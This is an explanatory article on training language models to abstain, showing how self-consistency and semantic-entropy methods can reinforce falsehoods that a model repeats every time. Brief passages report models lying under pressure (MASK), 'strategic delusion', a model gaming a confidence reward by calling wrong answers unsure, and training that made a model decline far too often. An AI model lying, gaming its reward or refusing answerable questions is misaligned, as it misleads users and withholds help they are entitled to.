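# When a language model is consistently wrong: the blind spot of honesty training based on self-consistency

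## Knowing, honesty and abstention in language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, state falsehoods as fluently as facts. One remedy is honesty training, which further trains a model to answer the questions it knows and say "I don't know" to the rest. Developers first have to sort questions into known and unknown, and checking every answer against a reference is slow and expensive. Some methods avoid this by asking the model the same question several times and treating agreement among the answers as a sign of knowledge.

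Training a model to abstain on questions it answers inconsistently fails when it repeats the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked for the lightest widely used structural metal and answers "aluminum" in every sample, though the correct answer is magnesium. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to each training question and measure how much they differ in meaning. If the answers differ a lot, the training target becomes "I don't know the answer". If they hardly differ, the target is the model's own answer. Ten answers of "aluminum" do not differ at all, so this procedure would train the model to keep answering "aluminum". The procedure does not compare answers with a reference because it was designed to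 work without one.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

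So the model attaches a probability distribution over answers to each question, and each run is one draw from it.

The temperature setting sharpens or flattens this distribution. A temperature below 1 moves probability towards the more likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards the less likely ones (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, lecture notes). At temperature T, the software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "aluminum" 90% and "magnesium" 10%, each being a single token. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 99 to 1, and at temperature 2 it becomes 75 to 25. The chance of drawing "aluminum" ten times in a row is then about 88% at temperature 0.5, 35% at temperature 1 and 6% at temperature 2.

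Whether a model's answers are unanimous therefore depends on both the model and the sampling setting. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and Tjandra and colleagues at 1.0, so a question that gets unanimous answers in the first set-up could get one or two different answers in the second.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but the same prompt often still produces different text from one run to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this variation in commercial services, and Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that the number of requests the server processes together changes with its load. The methods discussed here rely on the deliberate randomness of sampling, not on this accidental variation.

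Agreement is the share of a model's sampled answers to one question that have the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers name Paris, agreement is 70%, whether they say "The capital of France is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". Tjandra and colleagues use a related measure, semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings.

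### Abstention, confidence and calibration

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. Abstention can be full, as in "I don't know", or partial, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Many systems use a threshold rule, under which the model answers only if some confidence score is high enough.

The threshold has a simple justification in terms of scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so that guessing never costs anything. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions, with a penalty of t/(1−t) points for each error and zero for abstaining. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then expects

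p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 90% the penalty is nine points, and only answers with a better than 90% chance of being right are worth giving. The rule is sound as long as p really is the chance of being correct. If the score that stands in for p is the model's agreement with itself, "aluminum" clears the target easily and costs nine points.

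A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues use the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Calibration describes those days as a group. About one in five stays dry, and nobody can identify which from the forecast alone.

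Calibration also changes during training. A base model has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, and post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and that calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some outputs over others. They argue that learning to predict text naturally produces calibration and that post-training can reduce it. Honesty training is a form of post-training, so it can change the calibration it needs to measure.

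Finding individual errors requires a detector, meaning any method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. If two wrong answers get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two right ones get 0.5 and 0.1, the detector orders three of the four wrong-right pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half, so a detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

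### Honesty and truthfulness

Honesty training does not necessarily prevent false statements, because honesty and truthfulness are different properties. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) calls a system honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. It also calls a system undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. The paper gives the example of a company spokesperson who has not lied when she sincerely passes on something that her colleagues know to be false, though one might still say that the company has.

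The word "belief" is contested when applied to language models. Evans and colleagues thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the systems of 2021. Here it means a stable disposition to give a certain answer when nothing pushes the model toward a different one, leaving open whether there is anything more to it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition to measure lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put a model under pressure to say something false. Separately, without the pressure, they ask it about the same proposition three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. They record a belief if the answers are consistent and "no belief" if they are not. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the recorded belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

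By these definitions, a model that says "aluminum" every time, under pressure or not, is honest but wrong. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which fits the idea that they have more settled beliefs, but the checks do not test whether those beliefs are true.

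Honesty can instead be defined in terms of factual correctness. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) also want a model to answer what it knows and decline the rest, but they judge what it knows by how often it is right. In one of their methods, they sample several answers, check them against an answer key, and treat the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. If all ten answers are "aluminum" and that is wrong, the question counts as unknown and the model learns to decline it. Tjandra and colleagues' procedure would label the same question known because the answers agree, which can be checked without an answer key.

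Evans and colleagues also worried about aiming at honesty alone. If training rewards both a false statement and honesty, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They called this strategic delusion, and it is one reason they preferred standards of truthfulness. They were thinking mostly of systems with an incentive to state falsehoods. Agreement-based training can reinforce a falsehood without such an incentive, because it trains the model toward its settled answer, wherever that answer came from.

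### Scattered errors and consistent falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These are scattered errors, wrong answers that disagree with one another. Anyone who asked twice would have reason to doubt them, and a method that trains models to abstain when their samples disagree would catch this case.

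The aluminum answer is the other kind of error, which Tan and colleagues call a self-consistent error. They take the model's answer at temperature 0, draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5, and use a language-inference model to test whether all sixteen imply one another. If they do and the answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent; if even one differs, the error is inconsistent. In another of their examples, a model repeatedly answers "a new moon" when asked what phase the moon is in when the earth is between the moon and the sun. The correct answer is a full moon.

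Consistency is a matter of degree, though an all-or-nothing rule is convenient for sorting errors in an experiment. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Under the all-or-nothing rule this is an inconsistent error, yet if nine of the ten answers had been 2, a method with a lenient threshold would have accepted 2. The term "consistent falsehood" therefore covers wrong answers that a model gives in all or nearly all of its samples.

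### From majority vote to a measure of confidence

Self-consistency began as a way to raise scores on reasoning tests. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, sampled many chains of reasoning for each question, and chose the most common final answer. One of their examples is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Google's PaLM-540B model answered 40 when it took the most likely token at each step. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5%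 to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do, and the method depends on this. Textbooks have since adopted this hypothesis. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes incorrect paths as likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that voting can work even when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are spread out. If the other 70% is divided evenly among ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the right answer wins. But if one wrong answer gets the whole 70%, it wins, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more likely. The same guide lists steady improvement in accuracy with more samples as a property of the method. That may hold for the average over a benchmark, but it is false for any question whose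 most common answer is wrong.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also linked voting to confidence. They found that on GSM8K, the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which would give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". This claim was only about low agreement, and the evidence came from arithmetic. Treating high agreement as proof of knowledge on any subject is a much stronger claim. A word problem can be solved in several ways, and when different methods give the same answer, that is real evidence for it. Ten samples naming the lightest structural metal are probably closer to one lookup repeated ten times, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

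Still, agreement carries some information outside arithmetic. Wang and colleagues tested a model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, without giving it any documents to consult. Voting raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer from 28.9% to 33.8%.

Wang and colleagues also suggested that future work could use self-consistency to generate better data for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Their method applied only where answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. They wrote that extending it to free text would require a good way to measure whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

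## How agreement among samples is scored

A program that compares free-text answers by exact string counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) addressed this in *Semantic Uncertainty* by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They called the score semantic entropy, and Tjandra and colleagues later adopted it.

Methods of this kind sample several answers to one question, compare them in pairs, group those that mean the same, and compute a score from the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) writes this as U = F(S), a formula that does not include the correct answer. S is a table of how closely each answer matches each of the others, and F is the rule that turns the table into an uncertainty score U.

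### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a model answers the question about the lightest structural metal ten times, and five answers mean aluminum, three magnesium and two titanium. The simplest score is the majority share, the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one, which is 50% here. This score ignores how the other answers are distributed. A model that splits its answers evenly between two metals also gets 50%, as does one that says "aluminum" five times and names five other metals once each.

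Entropy uses the whole distribution. If a share p of the samples falls into each group, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the groups and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For the split of 5, 3 and 2 this gives

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats.

The entropy is 0.69 if the ten answers are split evenly between two metals, and 1.50 if five are "aluminum" and the other five are all different. It reaches its maximum for ten samples, ln 10 or about 2.30, when no two answers agree. Because this maximum grows with the number of samples, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by it, so 1.03 becomes 0.45.

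The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose three of the aluminum answers read "Aluminum" and two read "It's aluminum", two of the magnesium answers share one wording and the third has another, and the two titanium answers are identical. The entropy over exact strings is then 1.56 nats, of which about half a nat comes from differences in phrasing. Semantic entropy removes that part by applying the same formula to groups of answers with the same meaning.

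| Ten sampled answers | Majority share | Entropy over exact strings | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 aluminum, 3 magnesium, 2 titanium | 50% | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| 10 aluminum (false), in two wordings of 5 each | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 magnesium (true), in two wordings of 5 each | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because a single group has a share of 1, and ln 1 is zero regardless of the answers in the group.

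These figures use only counts. The original definition uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns to its answers. For a question x, the probability of a meaning c is the sum over all the answers s that express it:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), and SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x).

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", both would be 0.94.

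Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sums cover only the sampled ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, rescale the probabilities of the sampled meanings to add up to one. When a commercial model's probabilities are unavailable, they count the samples with each meaning instead, as in the table, and found this "discrete" version performs about as well.

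### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each one entails, or logically implies, the other. "Paris" implies nothing on its own, so they place the question in front of each answer. DeBERTa, a small language model trained on labelled sentence pairs to recognise entailment, then classifies the pair in each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Testing only one direction would be too loose, because "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse.

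The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Checking every pair of ten answers would take 45 comparisons, but this method needs only nine if all ten have the same meaning. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) points out that for multiple-choice questions, grouping by meaning reduces to matching the chosen letter, so the comparison needs no language model.

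Grouping mistakes distort the score. Splitting answers that mean the same thing raises the entropy, while merging answers that differ in meaning lowers it and can make inconsistent wrong answers look unanimous. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues' paper, a model asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The program wrongly split these answers and scored the difference as uncertainty. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind that paper, describes a system that wrongly merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to a question about what encephalitis inflames.

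For short answers, such mistakes are fairly rare. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the entailment test 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found 94% accuracy. In most of the errors, the test treated differently worded admissions of ignorance as different answers, so a model that consistently says it does not know can look undecided. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged and found 8% clearly wrong. On its two short-answer datasets, plain string matching detected errors slightly better than entailment did.

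The test is much less reliable on other material. Hoche and colleagues selected pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, and entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. On computer code, entailment models instead overstate agreement. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), they put all the sampled programs into one group for more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks, and the resulting scores were close to guessing. Grouping programs by whether they behave the same produced more varied groups and better detection.

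Several refinements therefore replace the entailment test. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (*Embedding Semantic Entropy*, 2026) convert answers into vectors and group those that lie close together, with competitive results. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, 2025) replace strict groups with graded similarities between pairs of answers. They prove that their score becomes ordinary discrete semantic entropy if similarity is constant within groups and absent between them.

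Hoche and colleagues change the method most, by training a new comparison model. Standard sentence vectors are poor at detecting factual differences. A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed had an average similarity of 0.91. So they sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark them against reference answers, and trained their comparison model to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. Using it in existing scores improved results in 120 of 126 test settings, and the best version reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. Although the training used correctness labels, the finished comparison model groups answers that agree whether or not they are correct. All three refinements still measure only how much the answers vary, so, like the original method, they would give ten clear repetitions of "aluminum"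 a high certainty score.

### What a small sample misses

A model that answers "aluminum" 90% of the time and "magnesium" 10% of the time has a semantic entropy of 0.33, but the estimate is zero if every sample is "aluminum". This happens 35% of the time with ten samples and 59% of the time with five, the number OATML calls plenty. Five samples may well be enough to rank questions by risk on average, but agreement among five is weak evidence that a model has only one answer to a particular question.

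McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared small samples with samples of 100 on five models and found that the usual estimate runs too low, because it leaves out meanings that have not come up yet. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. One of their formulas uses the species caught exactly once. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of these occurred once, the estimated total is

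kn / (n − f).

Ten samples in groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1 give an estimate of 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 meanings, which suggests that one is still unseen. McCabe and colleagues combine this formula with a second estimate based on graded entailment scores. Their corrected entropy detected wrong answers better than other direct estimates of semantic entropy.

Ten identical answers give 1 × 10 / 10 = 1, so the formula predicts no unseen meanings and the entropy stays at zero. The Miller–Madow correction, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* applies, also leaves it at zero, because it adds (k − 1)/2n and there is only one group. Both corrections therefore raise the entropy only when the samples disagree. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are better understood as indicators of "semantic diversity" than of factual error, and that models can be confidently wrong.

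Token probabilities can show how much of the model's probability the sampled answers cover, which the spread of answers does not. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) considers five sampled answers whose probabilities add up to 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in another, in the same proportions. Ordinary semantic entropy gives both cases the same score because it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The paper's version counts the missing probability as ignorance, and the score rises from 1.83 to 2.20 bits. It also treats "queen elizabeth" as a vaguer form of "queen elizabeth ii" instead of a rival answer. Under this method, a unanimous sample could score above zero if it covered little of the model's probability. However, some of the missing probability may belong to other wordings of the same answer, and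 if the model puts nearly all its probability on one falsehood, little is missing.

### Questions with more than one answer

A model that has learned every World Cup winner may still name a different team each time it is asked "Who won the World Cup?", because the question does not specify the sport or the year. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which more knowledge of the facts would not remove, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Semantic entropy adds the two together. Answers can also vary when a question is clear but has many acceptable answers. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 such questions, with up to 722 acceptable answers each.

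*Entropy Is Not Enough* tested uncertainty scores on two sets of ambiguous questions for which the true probabilities of the answers were known, and the scores performed close to random. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, lists self-consistency among the methods that work less well when users phrase things vaguely. One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately, which would stop a system from mistaking a vague question for a gap in knowledge. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that measuring ambiguity helps to predict errors, though its models need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. This remedy would not change the score of a clear question with ten identical answers.

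### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography contains dozens of claims, and two versions may agree on only some of them, so one score for the whole text means little. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) score each sentence separately in *SelfCheckGPT*. They generate one answer, draw 20 more to the same prompt, and check every sentence of the first against each of the others. They test five ways of checking, from word statistics to asking a language model whether the sample supports the sentence. With this last method, a sample counts as 0 if it supports the sentence and 1 if it does not, and the average is the sentence's score. A sentence giving a birthplace that 15 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

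If all 20 samples name the same wrong birthplace, the score is 0, the same as if they all named the right one. Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, containing 1,908 sentences that people had labelled for accuracy. A sentence is a coarse unit because it can combine a true claim with a false one.

Farquhar and colleagues split the text more finely. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online, and a language model broke these into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The questions are needed because a regenerated sentence might be about the person's family instead of their job. For each question, they computed the semantic entropy of the three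 answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions to get the claim's score. The method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

GPT-4 often replied that the information was unknown or not available. Because these replies would agree with one another, they would look certain. A special rule therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained such phrases.

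### The errors semantic entropy was meant to find

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on six models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five datasets that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They took 400 test questions from each dataset and removed any supporting passages to make the questions harder. Each model gave ten answers to each question at temperature 1, which were used to calculate the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1, which counted as its actual answer. GPT-4 compared that answer with the reference answer.

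Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy over token sequences. Showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needed no labelled examples, and the classifier did worse when it was tested on questions from a different dataset than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy's result was strong for 2024, but it still ranked about one in five pairs of one wrong and one right answer in the wrong order.

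Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They exclude models that are "consistently wrong" because they learned common misconceptions from their training data, models that lie in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They write that their method "does not guarantee factuality". OATML likewise tells practitioners in its post that semantic entropy can rule out a careless error with moderate confidence, but will not catch false information or a faulty style of reasoning that the model has learned, training that does not carry over to a new setting, or deliberate deception.

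The experiments scored semantic entropy on how well it detected all wrong answers, including consistent ones, so the paper treats 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The paper also infers that confabulations are a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat the classifier, which can in principle detect other kinds too. That inference is weak, because a simple classifier may lose because it detects consistent errors poorly, however many there are.

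In earlier results from Kuhn and colleagues, a model's ten answers to each CoQA question had an average of 1.77 distinct meanings when it got the question wrong and 1.27 when it got it right. Each set of ten answers has at least one meaning, and any set that disagrees has at least two, so an average of 1.77 means that for at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions, all ten answers had the same meaning. Some of these may be mistakes in grouping the answers or in marking them, since the paper marked answers by word overlap with the reference. The rest are wrong answers with the lowest possible semantic entropy.

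Grouping the answers better cannot reveal uncertainty that the answers do not show. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* notes that a consistently wrong model has zero semantic entropy, and suggests also looking at token probabilities, which might be low even when the answers agree. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes some failures of semantic entropy to the limits of entropy itself. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by the stage of computation at which they measure uncertainty, from internal states through token probabilities to meanings, and argues that each later stage carries less information. Its example is a mathematics question put to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, but the model's internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

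## How agreement is used to train a model to abstain

A program can use agreement as a filter by sampling ten answers to every question a user asks and withholding the reply if they disagree, but this multiplies the computation each question requires. In abstention training, developers instead score a few thousand questions for agreement in advance and fine-tune the model on the results, so that it learns to say "I don't know" without sampling several answers to each user's question.

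### From semantic entropy to training targets

For each question, Tjandra and colleagues collect a standard answer from the model they want to train, using a temperature of 0.1 to keep it close to what the model would normally say. They also sample ten answers at temperature 1.0 and use them to compute semantic entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold they choose, the training target for that question is "I don't know the answer". Otherwise, the target is the standard answer. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make each target more probable, token by token.

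The experiments used nine entropy thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 nats. With ten samples, the smallest entropy above zero is 0.33, when nine answers agree and one differs. At the lowest threshold, one differing answer therefore makes the training target "I don't know the answer", while at the highest, all ten answers must be different from one another. Unanimous answers have zero entropy, below every threshold, so a falsehood repeated in all ten samples always becomes a training target.

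Training may have little immediate effect on the falsehood. Fine-tuning minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the target. If the model already gives "aluminum" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and training changes little. If the probability is 0.9, ten samples will all be "aluminum" about a third of the time, and training then moves some of the remaining 10% to "aluminum", including any probability on "magnesium". So the procedure mostly preserves falsehoods that the model already produces almost every time, and it can strengthen those it produces less consistently.

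Writing the training targets requires no reference answers, but Tjandra and colleagues did use some to choose the threshold. They trained a model at each of the nine thresholds and kept the model that did best on 500 validation questions with known answers.

### R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U

Tjandra and colleagues compared their method with two others, both from *R-Tuning* (2023). R-Tuning takes one answer to each training question and checks it against the reference. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the target in its main form is always the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A variant called R-Tuning-R refuses outright. Tjandra and colleagues' version also does this, with "I don't know the answer" as the target after a wrong answer and the model's own answer as the target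 after a right one. Neither the main form nor this version would teach a model that says "aluminum" to repeat it, because the target would be "magnesium, but I am unsure" in the main form and "I don't know the answer" in this version.

R-Tuning-U does not use the reference answer. It samples several answers to each question, computes the entropy over their exact strings, and trains the model to abstain on the half of the questions with the highest entropy. Because this share is fixed, even a model that can correctly answer nearly all the training questions is trained to decline half of them. If every sample gives the same false answer in the same words, the entropy is zero and the question falls in the confident half, barring ties. When Tjandra and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with their own method, they replaced the even split with the nine thresholds they used for theirs.

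Full sentences cause a different problem for R-Tuning-U. Ten sentences that all name aluminum in different words have the maximum entropy, so the target becomes "I don't know". This replaces the false answer only because the wording varies, and ten differently worded sentences that correctly name Paris as the capital of France get the same target.

### Results against training with correct answers

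Tjandra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (Google searches) and SQuAD (reading comprehension, here without the passages). They ran every experiment once with answers of a few words and once with full sentences. They tested each trained model on the set used to train it and on the others.

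Accuracy on the answered questions would be a poor measure, because a model could score well by answering ten easy questions and declining the rest. They therefore introduced the accuracy-engagement distance. If a model answers C questions correctly and I incorrectly out of D, the distance is

√[(I² + (D − C)²) / 2D²].

The score ranges from 0 for a model that answers everything correctly to 1 for one that answers everything incorrectly, so lower is better, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse. In the paper's example, a model that is right on 70% of the questions it answers scores 0.30 if it answers all 2,500 and 0.71 if it answers only ten.

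| Average distance (lower is better) | Semantic entropy | R-Tuning (uses correct answers) | R-Tuning-U | Untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers, same question set | 0.364 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, same question set | 0.428 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Long answers, other question sets | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, other question sets | 0.473 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

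The semantic entropy figures are for the better of two versions, which used the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge whether answers matched. The paper's introduction reports reductions in "hallucination rates" of up to 30.1% for long answers and 8.7% for short ones. These are reductions in the distance, each relative to the weaker competitor in the first two rows (0.364 against R-Tuning-U's 0.521 for long answers, and 0.428 against R-Tuning's 0.469 for short ones). R-Tuning-U did much worse on long answers than the untrained model. Semantic entropy reduced the distance by about 4% for long answers and 8% for short ones compared with the untrained model.

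The best argument for the method is that it beat R-Tuning in all four rows, even though R-Tuning uses correct answers in training and this method does not. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that semantic entropy is a clearer training signal than correctness. This is plausible, because a single answer can be right or wrong by chance. However, R-Tuning used one answer per question and semantic entropy used ten, so the better results may have come from sampling more answers rather than from training without labels. A fairer comparison would have been with the method of Yang and colleagues, which also samples ten answers but counts how many are correct.

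A later test was less favourable to semantic-entropy tuning. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested them on ParaRel and three other datasets. Their reliability score combined how well a model keeps answering what it originally got right with how well it declines what it got wrong. R-Tuning beat semantic-entropy tuning in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Semantic-entropy tuning also made the Llama model decline far too often. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 9.2%.

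### Rewarding agreement answer by answer

An and Xu's own method, FiSCoRe, replaces fixed targets with reinforcement learning. The model writes ten responses to a question, each containing an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". An and Xu count "unsure" as abstaining. An entailment model then groups the answers by meaning. A response gets a confidence reward of 1 if its word is "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if its word is "unsure" and its group has fewer than five. Otherwise it gets 0. If six answers are "aluminum" and four are "magnesium", the reward goes to "aluminum" responses with "sure" and "magnesium" responses with "unsure".

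Ten responses of "aluminum" would earn the full confidence reward because they all agree. An and Xu added a second reward for matching the reference answer, so that the model would not settle on "a uniform but incorrect answer". FiSCoRe therefore uses correct answers as well as agreement.

The second reward does not help if the model never produces the correct answer. The training algorithm scores each of the ten responses by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all ten say "aluminum", eight of them "sure" and two "unsure". None matches the reference, so the accuracy reward is zero for all ten and does not affect their scores. The confidence reward is 1 for the eight and 0 for the two, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The "sure" responses therefore score +0.5 and the "unsure" ones −2, so the update makes the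 model less likely to express doubt about aluminum. If even one response said "magnesium", the accuracy reward would raise its score, and training could begin to correct the answer.

An and Xu also tested what happens without the accuracy reward. The Qwen model did not become confidently wrong but abstained on almost everything. They explain that it could collect the confidence reward by giving low-agreement wrong answers and calling them unsure. (Methods that reward a model simply for giving the majority answer push it the other way.)

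With both rewards, FiSCoRe did well on new question sets. After training on ParaRel, the Llama model scored 70.8 for reliability on TriviaQA, compared with 49.5 for R-Tuning and 47.7 for semantic-entropy tuning. Reinforcement learning on the semantic-entropy training data reached 65.0, so the training algorithm, rather than the finer reward, seems to account for much of the improvement.

### Successors in 2026

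The closest label-free successor, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), replaces sampling with the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's most likely answer. It trains the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to give its own answer on the rest. The paper compares this with an otherwise identical version that uses labels to train the model to abstain on the questions it got wrong. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, there was no detectable difference on any model when both versions answered about the same share of questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, 44.5% of answers were wrong before training, 14.9% after training with labels and 16.4% after training without them.

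This is surprising, because the labels, unlike token probability, mark confident errors. The labels may have added little because the test questions were about different people and things from the training questions. Learning that one confident answer was wrong helps with another only if the model can distinguish both from its correct answers. The same might be true of R-Tuning in the earlier comparison. But each test used 700 questions and one training run per model, so it could have missed a modest advantage for labels.

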